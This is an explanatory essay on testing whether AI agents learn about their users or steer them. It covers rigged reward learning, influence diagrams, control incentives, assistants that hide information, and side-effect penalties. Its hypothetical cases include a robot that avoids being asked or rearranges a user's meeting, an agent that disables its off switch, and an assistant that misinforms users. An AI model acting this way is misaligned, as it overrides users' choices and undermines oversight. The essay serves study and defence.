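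An influenceable process can lead an agent to lose on purpose, as in this chess example. A coin decides which side the agent will play, white on heads and black on tails, and the agent's reward is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent may reverse the reward without changing sides. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the reversal, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. An assessor who looked only at the expected probabilities would find nothing wrong. If she looked at the case of heads, she would see that the reversal changes the probability of a reward for white winning from 1 to 0. Armstrong's stronger condition calls for this case-by-case comparison.

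In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey guesses that an unriggable process is like a treatment with no average effect, and an uninfluenceable one is like a treatment with no effect on any individual. A drug that helps half of its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, even though it affects every patient.

Unriggable processes of the middle kind can also become riggable when the agent learns more. *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives an example in which the child finds one parent's diary. If the diary shows that her mother favours banking, the two parents are no longer equally likely to choose it, and the process becomes riggable. If the parents agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary changes both chances equally and the process stays unriggable. So an agent that passes the test may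 fail it later, after learning more about the people it can ask. An assessor should therefore look for a reason why different ways of asking would give the same answer.

She can't get that reason from the agent's observations alone. Armstrong, Leike and their co-authors prove that every unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The post describes the uninfluenceable process as a ghost that has opinions about the child's career and possesses whichever parent she asks. If she can ask only one question, she would get each answer exactly as often from the ghost as from two independent parents.

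### The envelope

Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function written in an envelope an hour ago. If the agent follows the instruction properly, it can't influence what it learns. If the instruction instead refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward function. Armstrong and colleagues repair the second instruction by changing it to the reward function that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it can't learn from its own note what would otherwise have been there. This repair works for any learning process.

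To apply this in general, a designer picks a default policy and defines the right objective as what the learning process would have concluded had the agent followed that policy. For the delivery robot, the default might be to ask the user at lunch in plain words. The right address is then whatever she would have said, even if the robot never goes near the restaurant, so it no longer gains anything by avoiding her.

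The designer still has to choose a default, and the robot has to work out what would have happened under it. A purely algebraic method can also make a process unriggable, but it can produce strange objectives. In one example, the agent maximises one and a half times one reward function minus half of another. It would then have a reason to lower the second reward, even though that reward function might have described what somebody wanted.

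### What the agents did on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the ordinary and counterfactual versions of the career question on a grid of twelve squares. From the starting square, the father is one step away and the mother two. Money lies on one side and a stethoscope on the other. Picking up the money scores 10 if banker is the right career, and picking up the stethoscope scores 1 if doctor is. Each turn subtracts 0.1. The ordinary agent treats the first answer it hears as the right career, and stays at 50–50 if it asks nobody. The counterfactual agent's default is to go to the mother, so it treats whatever she would say as the right career. The researchers also used what she would say as the right career when calculating the scores.

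| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent did | Its reward by its own count | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, then followed his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
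| Both the same, either career equally likely | Asked the father, then followed his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the agent already knows that its mother will say "banker". It still goes to ask her, because the money counts in full only once her answer is in its history. The question is pointless and loses the agent 0.4. An assessor who gave credit for every question would rate this agent above the counterfactual agent, which went straight to the money.

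When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids the question. It can predict the answer, but until it hears that answer, it values the money at half of 10. It takes the money for a nominal reward of 4.9, and its true reward is −0.1. When all four combinations of answers are possible, the agent asks its father because he is nearer. That would be sensible if his answer were as good as the mother's, but the parents disagree half the time, and when they do, the agent ends up with −0.3.

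The results of these runs follow from the definitions. The runs confirm that a standard learning algorithm arrives at the bad policies, but they don't show how often real systems behave this way. The true score of 2.45 also depends on the researchers' decision that the mother is right.

### Paying for one answer and not another

The theory does give assessors a sign to look for, which is that the agent accepts a loss on every candidate objective to change the answer it will get. In the example of the child whose mother will say "banker" and whose father will say "doctor", we can add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career is right. An agent that maximises the reward it ends up with still asks the mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. The penalty is equally bad for a future banker and a future doctor, so neither candidate objective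 justifies accepting it, and the agent gains only the answer "banker" instead of "doctor".

Armstrong and colleagues call it sacrificing reward with certainty when an agent chooses a policy even though another is sure to do better on every candidate objective. The pointless question on the grid is a milder instance, since going straight to the money beats checking first, whichever career is right. They prove that an agent maximising its expected reward under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. Under a riggable process, the agent may make no sacrifice with its actual rewards, though some relabelling of those rewards would lead it to make one. A sacrifice is therefore strong evidence that the process is riggable, but an assessor who finds none can conclude little.

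Ordinary questions also lower the agent's score under every objective. ASK lowers the delivery robot's score by 0.05 whether the user wants the parcel at home or at the office. But the robot asks without knowing what she will answer, and if she says "office", it changes where the parcel goes. Accepting a lower score is suspicious when the agent already knows the answer it will get, or when it turns down an equally reliable way of asking that would lower its score less.

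The assessor also needs the candidate objectives and the rule for updating them, either from the agent's records or from its design, because behaviour alone can't show whether the learning process is riggable. An agent of this kind in effect maximises a single reward function, which averages the candidates according to what its learning process would conclude. Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody can deduce from that function whether the process is riggable. An agent built simply to like visiting the mother would take the same walk as one that was rigging its career.

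### When the answer is a ruling

This is easier to apply to the printer paper than to the reading lamp, whose place isn't settled until the user decides. If her answer depends on when and how the robot asks, each way of asking is like asking a different parent. Suppose she would say "home" 50% of the time if the robot asked at lunch and 80% of the time if it asked in the evening, when she is sitting on her sofa. The robot can then raise the chance of "home" by 30 percentage points by waiting until evening.

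Armstrong lists many ways an agent can shift the answer it expects. It can choose whom to ask, ask when people are tired, use ambiguous words or leading questions, or pick its examples. For instance, people react differently to diverting a train with a lever so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally much alike. An agent that has to generalise from simple cases could present whichever version gets the answer it prefers. *cake or death toy model for corrigibility* illustrates the choice of whom to ask with a hundred people called Harry, who all say "Cake!", and one Gertrude, who says "Death!". Death is the easier task, so an agent looking for an easy objective would ask Gertrude.

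Uninfluenceable learning is therefore usually too strict a requirement for a ruling. An assessor can ask for something closer to unriggable learning, in which the chance of each answer stays the same across all reasonable ways of putting the question. Even that isn't sufficient, because if the robot persuades the user to toss a coin for the lamp, the chance of "home" stays at one half even though she hasn't decided anything.

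The envelope doesn't help much here either. A robot that follows what she would have said at lunch will treat her considered answer in the evening only as evidence of her lunchtime answer. This is a good defence against a robot that waits until she is on the sofa to ask, but it treats her poorly if she has thought about the question since lunch and changed her mind.

Armstrong, Leike and their co-authors conclude that a learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to avoid rigging has to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. They leave open whether some "almost unriggable" process might be easier to specify and modify. People modify the process at run time whenever they rule on a new question, so an agent that lets them do this is almost bound to have some influence over their rulings. The assessor shouldn't treat that influence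 alone as a fault, but should check whether the agent used it.

### The five actions

For the robot, the comparison is between the 60% it now gives to home and the probability it can expect to give to home after each action:

| Action | Expected probability of home | Cost on both objectives | What the cost buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASK | 0.6 | 0.05 | Her answer |
| DETOUR | 0.6 | 0.02 | No answer |
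| REARRANGE | 1.0 | 0.02 | "Home" |
| BLANKET PERMISSION | 0.6 | 0 | – |
| HOLD | 0.6 | 0.10 | Her answer |

ASK passes the test as long as the robot words its question neutrally. The robot expects to end at 100% for home six times in ten and at 0% four times in ten, for an average of 60%.

DETOUR also leaves the probability at 0.6, even though it is the clearest case of steering away. The steering shows in what the robot gives up, because the ordinary route would leave it 0.02 better off on both objectives even if it ignored the user. An agent that accepts this loss may have a riggable learning process, or it may be judging a correction by its current objective, as the best-guess and mixture robots do. If the robot has already worked out that the user would say "office", DETOUR also fails the probability test, because asking would lower the probability of "home" to zero and the detour keeps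 it at 0.6.

HOLD passes if the user's answer doesn't depend on the delay. But ASK would have got the same answer at half the cost, so an assessor should ask why the robot preferred to wait. It may have had a good reason, such as not interrupting the user's lunch. In the lamp case, it may have been waiting for the sofa.

BLANKET PERMISSION passes both parts of the test because the probability doesn't change and the robot gives up nothing, but the test can't show whether she understood what she was agreeing to.

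REARRANGE fails the test if the robot is learning which address is right, because moving her meeting raises the probability of home from 0.6 to 1.0. It passes if the robot's objective has always been to bring the parcel to wherever she will be that afternoon. That objective is fixed, so moving the meeting changes her afternoon but not what the robot learns. A commenter on *learning and manipulating learning* gives the extreme example of an agent whose fixed objective is to make its teacher smile. Its learning process is unriggable, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with drugs.

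## Testing whether an action gathers information or changes the outcome

A robot can learn about its user honestly and still steer her. If its only objective is to bring a parcel to wherever she will be that afternoon, it gains nothing by corrupting its evidence about her location, but it can avoid having to ask by controlling where she goes. To catch this, an assessor has to trace whether each action earns its reward by gathering information or by changing the outcome.

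### An honest learner that moves a meeting

Suppose the user has a meeting this afternoon. This morning she decided whether to hold it at home or at the office, and she wants the parcel wherever she will be. The robot puts the chance of home at 60%. Nothing it does now can change what she decided this morning, so its learning process is uninfluenceable. It treats her decision as a fact to discover, so ASK is still worth 0.95 and DETOUR 0.58. But REARRANGE is worth more than either:

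0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

The robot therefore chooses REARRANGE. Once the meeting is a video call, home is the right address whatever she had planned. The robot learns nothing about her plan and still gives a 60% chance that she chose home, but the plan no longer affects where the parcel should go. The candidate objectives now agree because the robot changed the meeting, whereas with the birthday parcel on Monday they agreed because her husband was away.

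Now suppose she wanted to see her colleagues in person, and missing them is as bad for her as losing 0.30 of the reward. The robot's candidate objectives depend only on where the parcel ends up, so it still scores REARRANGE at 0.98. The true value of REARRANGE is 0.68, lower than that of ASK or even HOLD.

A robot with an uninfluenceable learning process can therefore still steer away. It does so here because of what the candidate objectives omit, and a small addition to them would correct this. REARRANGE beats ASK by only 0.03, so the robot would ask if it thought there was more than a one-in-ten chance that she minded this much.

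### Drawing the decision

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision in which arrows run from causes to effects. Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the fact at the other end when it chooses. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to read an agent's incentives from such a diagram. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

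For the delivery robot, let the decision be its final choice of address. An assessor could draw these nodes:

| Node | Kind | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Her habits | Chance | Past orders, her plan |
| Past orders | Chance | Summary of orders, choice of address |
| Summary of orders | Chance | Choice of address |
| Her plan for the meeting | Chance | Her reply, her whereabouts |
| Her reply | Chance | Choice of address |
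| Her whereabouts | Chance | Parcel in the right place |
| Choice of address | Decision | Parcel in the right place |
| Parcel in the right place | Utility | – |

She then works through three steps:

1. Delete the information links that carry nothing useful. The robot sees the summary of orders, but it also sees the orders themselves, so the summary adds nothing. The formal test is called d-separation. It checks whether the agent's other observations block every route by which a fact could tell it something about the utility.
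2. Follow the arrows forward from each remaining node. If they lead to the utility node, the agent could gain from control over the node they started from.
3. Check whether the path runs through the decision. If it does, the agent gains by being better informed. If the path goes round the decision, the agent gains by changing the outcome.

Her reply affects the utility only through the choice of address, so the robot gains by making the reply informative, which ASK does. REARRANGE instead acts on her location, which affects the utility without going through that choice.

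Everitt and colleagues illustrate the same difference with a system that recommends how many calories someone should eat to stay fit. The right number depends on how active the person is, but the system has only a step count from a fitness tracker. It could do better by updating the tracker's firmware, which would make the count more accurate, or by getting the person to exercise more, which would make her fitter. Something can also be informative even when changing it has no effect on the outcome. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, but dirtying them some other way would not make the person fitter.

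One node can offer both kinds of gain. The user's plan affects both what she replies and where she goes. If the robot had asked her before she made up her mind, its question might have shaped the plan, and so changed both her reply and where she went. The reading lamp is such a case, because the user decides where it should go only when the robot asks. A diagram can show that such a question has two effects, but it can't stop the question from influencing the user's plan.

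### When an agent has a reason to control something

The 2019 method counts too many things as incentives. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that under the 2019 definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so. They added a requirement that the agent's decision can affect the variable.

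Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call the result an instrumental control incentive, which is an agent's incentive to influence a variable because its utility runs through that variable. To test for one, take the agent's best policy and change a single variable, X, to the value it would have had under some other decision d. Leave everything else as it was. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

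expected utility with X as it would be under d ≠ expected utility.

The robot's best policy is REARRANGE, worth 0.98. If her whereabouts were what they would have been on the ordinary route, but the robot still delivered to her home and the rearrangement still counted against it, the expected value would be 0.58. The difference is 0.40, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive over her whereabouts.

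A diagram permits such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, so the assessor has to draw the right decision. The diagram above contains no such path because the user's whereabouts don't depend on the robot's choice of address. The path appears if the assessor draws the robot's lunchtime decision, when it chose among its five actions. That diagram also has a path through the user's reply, because asking affects what the robot hears and then where it goes. Since the criterion also flags honest asking, the assessor still needs to check whether the path runs through a later choice by the agent.

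Everitt, Carey and their co-authors apply the criterion to a system that recommends posts and earns reward from clicks. The designers want it to adapt to the user's interests, but not to show her polarising posts that make her clicks easier to predict. The opinions she starts with affect her clicks, but the system can't change them, so it can only adapt to them. Her later opinions lie on a path from the posts to the clicks, so the system has an incentive to influence them.

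Their remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing her opinions then no longer increases the reward, but offering posts she would like still does. The remedy works only if the model predicts what she would have clicked on with her original opinions. If the training data include clicks she made after earlier posts had changed her mind, the system can again be rewarded for influencing her. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if it were the only one the system offered.

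An agent can have an incentive to control something without acting for that reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. An assessor who finds a path has therefore shown that the robot had something to gain from moving the meeting, but not that it moved the meeting for that reason. The absence of a path is more conclusive, because if nothing leads from the agent's decision to an outcome, the agent can't have caused it, intentionally or otherwise.

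The criterion also ignores side effects, as Everitt, Carey and their co-authors acknowledge. The robot's action leads to the loss of a face-to-face meeting, but no arrow leads from that loss to the robot's utility, so the criterion doesn't mark it. An assessor can deal with this by drawing the diagram twice, first with the objective the robot maximises and then with everything the user cares about. Any arrow that appears only in the second drawing shows something the candidate objectives omit.

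### Assistants that hide things for the user's benefit

Giving people less information is not always a sign of bad faith, although an assessor might infer that it is from DETOUR, which works by keeping the user from seeing something. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) provides the main counterexample to that inference. In its games, the AI assistant shares the human's goal, so it has no aims of its own to conceal. Only the human knows what the goal is, and each may see only part of the situation.

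They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if somebody who doesn't know the true state of the world could produce the second from the first by leaving things out or adding noise. DETOUR doesn't quite fit the definition, because its immediate reward is lower than the ordinary route's. A closer fit would be a robot that shows its destination on a screen and switches the screen off as it passes her table.

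Emmons and his co-authors find three reasons why a perfectly well-meaning assistant might interfere. One is that it may know something the human doesn't. In their example, a user asks her computer to list the versions of CUDA, a software package, that she can install. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only some of those will work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones will work but can't tell her. It can only remove versions from the list, so it removes the incompatible ones, and she chooses well from the rest without suspecting that any are missing.

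An assistant may also interfere to find out what she prefers. Suppose she is choosing between two machines for a computing job. She cares a lot whether a machine is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the processor's brand. If both machines have ordinary processors, her choice shows only which brand she likes. The assistant will later have to choose a machine for her, so it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks. The assistant reduces its uncertainty about her wishes by misinforming her about the machines.

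Finally, less information can help someone who makes mistakes. In this example, a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal chances. A long manual page says which setting is better and by how much, and a short summary says only which is better. The model of human error, called Boltzmann rationality, makes mistakes likelier when the options are close in value. With its parameter set to 1, she chooses the better setting with these probabilities:

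| What she reads | What she compares | Chance of choosing the better setting | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 (the average of 1 and 7) against 0 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 1 | 1 against 0 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 7 | 7 against 0 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

The manual averages 3.86, slightly less than the summary, so the assistant does better by withholding it. The result depends heavily on the error model. A real person who read that one setting was better by 1 would presumably choose it more than 73% of the time.

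The answer also depends on whether the assessor looks at one action or at the assistant's whole policy. A shortened list of versions is less informative than the full list if the user doesn't know why the other versions are missing. If she knows that the assistant always removes exactly the incompatible ones, the short list gives her more information than the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies includes actions that interfere, but that every game has at least one optimal pair in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere.

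That second result is weaker than it sounds, because the optimal pair may require the human to follow a convention that nobody follows without prior agreement. With the two machines, for example, she could reveal her preference by picking the left-hand machine if she generally likes graphics chips and the right-hand one if she doesn't. If she instead picks the machine she likes better, the assistant's best response interferes even at the level of the whole policy.

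Letting the user and the assistant communicate removes most of these reasons to interfere. If the assistant can send the user messages, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions, since the assistant can tell her which versions will work. In the case of the two machines, she must be able to tell the assistant what she prefers. If both can send messages, the assistant doesn't need to interfere even if she takes everything she sees at face value. Emmons and his co-authors warn that real messages take time and effort, and that people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other. The theorems also don't cover a user who makes mistakes, as in the manual page example, where neither side has private information to share.

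They also ran a simulation in which a human chose one of five products. Each product's value was the sum of two attributes, and the human could see only one of them. The assistant could see the other attribute for some products, and could hide products from her. When it had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average result. The more it knew, the more products it had to hide to get the best average result. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as it could, which in effect made the choice for her.

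An assessor who finds that an agent withheld something should therefore check what the agent knew, whether it could have told the person directly, and whether the person knew how it selected what to show. The robot that switches off its screen does badly on all three. It knows nothing about the user's plans that she doesn't, it could have spoken to her, and she doesn't know that it hides its destination.

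### Asking about things that have not happened

Asking about imaginary events comes closest to pure information gathering, because the events the agent describes never take place. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), a system that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and DeepMind built on this principle.

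The system first learns from recordings of random behaviour to predict how its surroundings respond to actions. It then uses those predictions to compose imaginary sequences of behaviour, and asks the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict her labels. The system repeats the process until she is satisfied, and an agent acts on what the networks have learned only after that.

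The ideal question has the highest value of information, but computing this is impractical in complicated settings, so ReQueST uses four substitutes. It shows the user behaviour for which its networks' predictions differ, behaviour they score very high, behaviour they score very low, and behaviour unlike anything she has labelled.

The trolley problem shows why invented cases are useful. A driver can let a train continue towards several people or divert it towards one. Someone who counts lives and someone who refuses to cause harm will give the same labels if the current track has fewer people than the other, or if either track is empty. Their labels differ only in the unusual case where there is someone on the other track but more people on the current one. A system that learned only from everyday situations might never encounter that case.

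In a simple navigation task, the agent trained with ReQueST never entered an unsafe area, while agents trained by the older methods failed 75% of the time. The older methods found the goal early and stopped exploring before they learned about the trap. But the users in these experiments were simulated, and *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) notes that the method had worked only in simulations with fairly simple dynamics. The system also has to balance informative questions against realistic ones, since people can't judge behaviour that makes no sense to them.

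The delivery robot's two candidate objectives both score REARRANGE at 0.98, so a search for questions on which they disagree would miss it. A search for the behaviour the robot rates most highly would find it immediately. The user would then see an imaginary afternoon in which the robot moves her meeting so that she can receive a parcel. She could label it as bad, and the robot's objectives would then include the missing 0.30 before it had moved anything.

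The method assumes that the user already knows how she would rate each case. When she doesn't, as with the lamp, an imaginary example can help form her opinion, and the system chooses which examples she sees.

### Taking away the reason to steer

Designers can also try to remove the incentive without listing everything the user cares about. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate state", which means parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, such as people's political beliefs.

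Under a path-specific objective, the agent earns credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. The designer picks a default action, works out what the delicate part would have been under it, and scores every other action with that value. For the robot, the delicate part would be the user's whereabouts and the default would be the ordinary route, so every action earns reward according to where she had planned to be. REARRANGE falls to 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.58 and ASK stays at 0.95, so the robot asks, without anyone having to work out how much she minds losing her meeting.

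Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the second agent takes the short route, since it is clear and the agent had nothing to gain by causing the fall. Likewise, if one of the user's colleagues moves the meeting, the delivery robot can go to the user's new location.

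An agent without an incentive to change something may change it anyway. In a simulation of content recommendation, path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, without much loss of accuracy. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences a little. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that unplanned side effects are unlikely to harm it, and Farquhar and his co-authors say that stability seems hard to prove. When the agent acts over more than one step, experiments alone can't measure the effects that the method has to separate, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate, which is an ethical question. A designer who forgot that the user cares about her meeting might also forget to protect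 her whereabouts.

One version of the method holds the delicate part at its current value. When that part is a person's preferences, this removes the agent's reason to push her towards new ones, but it can also give the agent a reason to hold her to the old ones, which is a risk. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie currently approves of and then maximises that over many conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. They call this "reward lock-in".

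*MONA* (2025) takes a different approach and limits how far ahead the agent optimizes. It applies the instrumental control criterion to agents that act in several steps. At each step, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. The proposed agent has one only over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval it receives for that step. Such a robot would have no reason of its own to arrange the user's afternoon. It would also have no reason of its own to ask her anything, since the benefit of asking comes later, at delivery. Whoever gives the approval would have to reward asking the question and refuse to reward moving the meeting.

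### Where the diagrams fall short

Most of these results cover a single decision. The robot makes at least two, at lunch and at delivery, and the usual workaround is to assume a fixed rule for the later one. Other people's decisions also complicate the analysis, since the user may change her plans when she sees what the robot is doing. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the analysis of interventions to diagrams with several agents.

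The conclusions also depend on someone drawing the diagram's arrows correctly. Everitt and colleagues argue in their 2021 paper that this is easier than it sounds, because many causal relations follow from the designer's own choices about the agent and its objective. That helps a developer more than an outside assessor, who may have to guess what an agent is maximising.

Diagrams show that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. If the penalty for rearranging the user's day were 0.20 instead of 0.02, REARRANGE would be worth 0.80 and the robot would ask, but the diagram would be the same. A diagram can also suggest an incentive that is absent under the actual numbers. Once the robot has a perfectly reliable reply, past orders add no information about her plan, but the diagram still connects them. These criteria all describe agents that choose optimally, which real agents seldom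 do.

An AI's answers, like its questions, can change the world. The 2019 paper considers a question-answering system that earns reward when its answers turn out to be correct. If investors trust the system, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt can cause the bankruptcy and earn it the reward. (A system that makes predictions about many users at once can also both learn about the world and steer it.) One proposed fix is to toss a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer but the system earns nothing for it. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system earns its reward once the truth is known. The system is therefore rewarded only for answers that cannot influence the world.

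### Blocking one path at a time

An assessor can use a simulator to test whether a robot's action gathers information or changes the outcome. She can let the robot act but withhold the user's reply, or let it hear the reply but keep the user's whereabouts as originally planned. An action that gathers information should lose its value in the first case, and one that changes the outcome should lose its value in the second.

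| Action | Worth to the robot | With her reply withheld | With her whereabouts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASK | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| DETOUR | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| REARRANGE | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| BLANKET PERMISSION | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| HOLD | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

These figures assume that the robot eventually delivers to her home if it gets no reply, and that she doesn't correct it after giving it blanket permission.

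HOLD and REARRANGE had identical scores when the assessor counted questions and measured confidence. This test clearly distinguishes them, because the value of HOLD depends on what the user says, while REARRANGE is worth just as much if the robot never hears from her. The test classifies ASK as information gathering, which is right for the parcel. For the lamp, the assessor would also have to check whether the question shaped the answer.

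DETOUR doesn't change across its row because the robot gains nothing from it through learning or control. The detour blocks the user's path to the robot. An assessor who finds a robot taking it should re-examine how the robot scores corrections.

BLANKET PERMISSION doesn't change either, because the diagram has no node for what the user has agreed to. If the robot's objective included a penalty for acting without permission, her agreement would remove the penalty whether or not the robot learned where she wanted the parcel. In a diagram with that node added, the path from her agreement to the robot's utility would bypass the choice of address, so getting her to agree would count as changing the outcome.

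## Testing which choices an action closes off

The simulator test detects no fault in DETOUR, although DETOUR is the clearest case of steering away. Its fault is that it leaves the user fewer choices than ASK once the robot has set off. After ASK, she can have the parcel at home or at the office, but after DETOUR she can't have it at the office because she can't reach the robot before it delivers.

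An assessor can tell the two apart by checking whether the AI's action removes one of people's choices or their chance to decide later. Steering away from the question does this, whereas finding out what people want leaves them able to choose either way.

### Outcomes and the chance to be asked

An option over outcomes is a result that someone can still bring about, such as having the parcel at the office. The option to be asked lasts as long as someone can ask her before the answer stops mattering. An action can close one of these options and leave the other open. After REARRANGE, the robot can ask "home or office?" all afternoon, but it can't act on "office" because she won't be there. Halfway through DETOUR, the robot can still drive to the office, but nobody has asked her.

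The assessor can measure the option to ask by how much value and time the robot would lose by using it. At the shop, the robot would have lost 0.05 by asking. On the detour, it would first have to turn back. If turning back loses another 0.02, the total loss is 0.07, which is still far less than the 0.4 the answer is worth. After delivery, no answer can change where the parcel went.

The user can still decide where the reading lamp goes after the robot delivers it. If she can carry it to the office the next morning, the robot has delayed her decision by a day and added a trip. If the robot has screwed the lamp to her bedroom wall, moving it takes more work.

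In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) draw a similar distinction for agents whose designers may have given them the wrong objective. The agent must remain able to pursue the right objective, and the designers must remain able to install it.

### Measuring what remains reachable

Researchers built the main measures to stop agents causing side effects, meaning damage that the designer forgot to penalise. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from one state of the world, x, to another, y:

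R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves

N is the number of steps the journey takes, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never arrive. Relative reachability compares the state s after the agent's action with a baseline state s′:

loss = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over all states y

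The agent's reward falls by β times this loss, where β sets how much the designer cares about side effects.

A simpler penalty than relative reachability depends only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It treats breaking one vase and breaking a hundred as equally bad, since neither can be undone. In one test grid, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push it into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Strictly speaking, the agent can't undo either push, because it ends up on the far side of the box. It pushed the box into the corner under the simpler penalty but aside under relative reachability, which penalizes the corner push more because it makes many more states unreachable.

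Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|, summed over the auxiliary functions

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward, discounted for delay, that the agent could collect on function i after taking action a. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ × penalty / scale, where the scale is usually the total it could collect after doing nothing. The auxiliary functions needn't include the right objective. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in a small grid world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary functions with a panel of overseers.

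The vertical bars mean that the penalty applies to gains as well as losses, which matters for whether people can correct the agent. An agent that dodges its off switch can achieve more than one that has been switched off, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage dodging. In a grid where the agent had two time steps to disable the switch, the versions that penalised only losses disabled it, while the full version let itself be switched off. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the agent's actions with doing nothing throughout. They add that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements people want.

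### What the robot's actions close

Both measures count what the *agent* can reach, but an assessor looking for steering has to count what the people around it can reach. In the delivery robot example, an address scores 1 if the parcel can reach the user there as soon as it would by the ordinary route, 0.9 if it would arrive an hour later, and 0 if it can't reach her there today. The ordinary route scores 1 for both addresses, since she can redirect the robot as it passes her table. An action's loss is the average drop in score across the two addresses, which is relative reachability with a discount factor of 0.9 per hour.

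In the table, her colleagues are assumed to have accepted the video call, so nobody can restore the office meeting. The robot with blanket permission is assumed to take the ordinary route and to obey if she stops it.

| Action | Loss in what the robot can reach | Loss in what the user can reach | Cost of still putting the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASK | 0 | 0 | Already put |
| DETOUR | 0 | 0.50 | 0.07, until delivery |
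| REARRANGE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05, but the robot can't act on "office" |
| BLANKET PERMISSION | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| HOLD | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

DETOUR would pass if the assessor counted only what the robot can reach, but it fails when she counts what the user can reach. By the second count, DETOUR and REARRANGE close off equally much for the user, but the robot can undo DETOUR for 0.02 until it delivers and can't undo REARRANGE. BLANKET PERMISSION closes off nothing as long as the user can still stop the robot, though it may keep later questions from coming up.

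### Choosing the baseline

These figures measure an action's effects against a baseline, which here is the ordinary route. With a different baseline, the test can miss an agent that is steering, or give an agent that isn't steering a reason to interfere.

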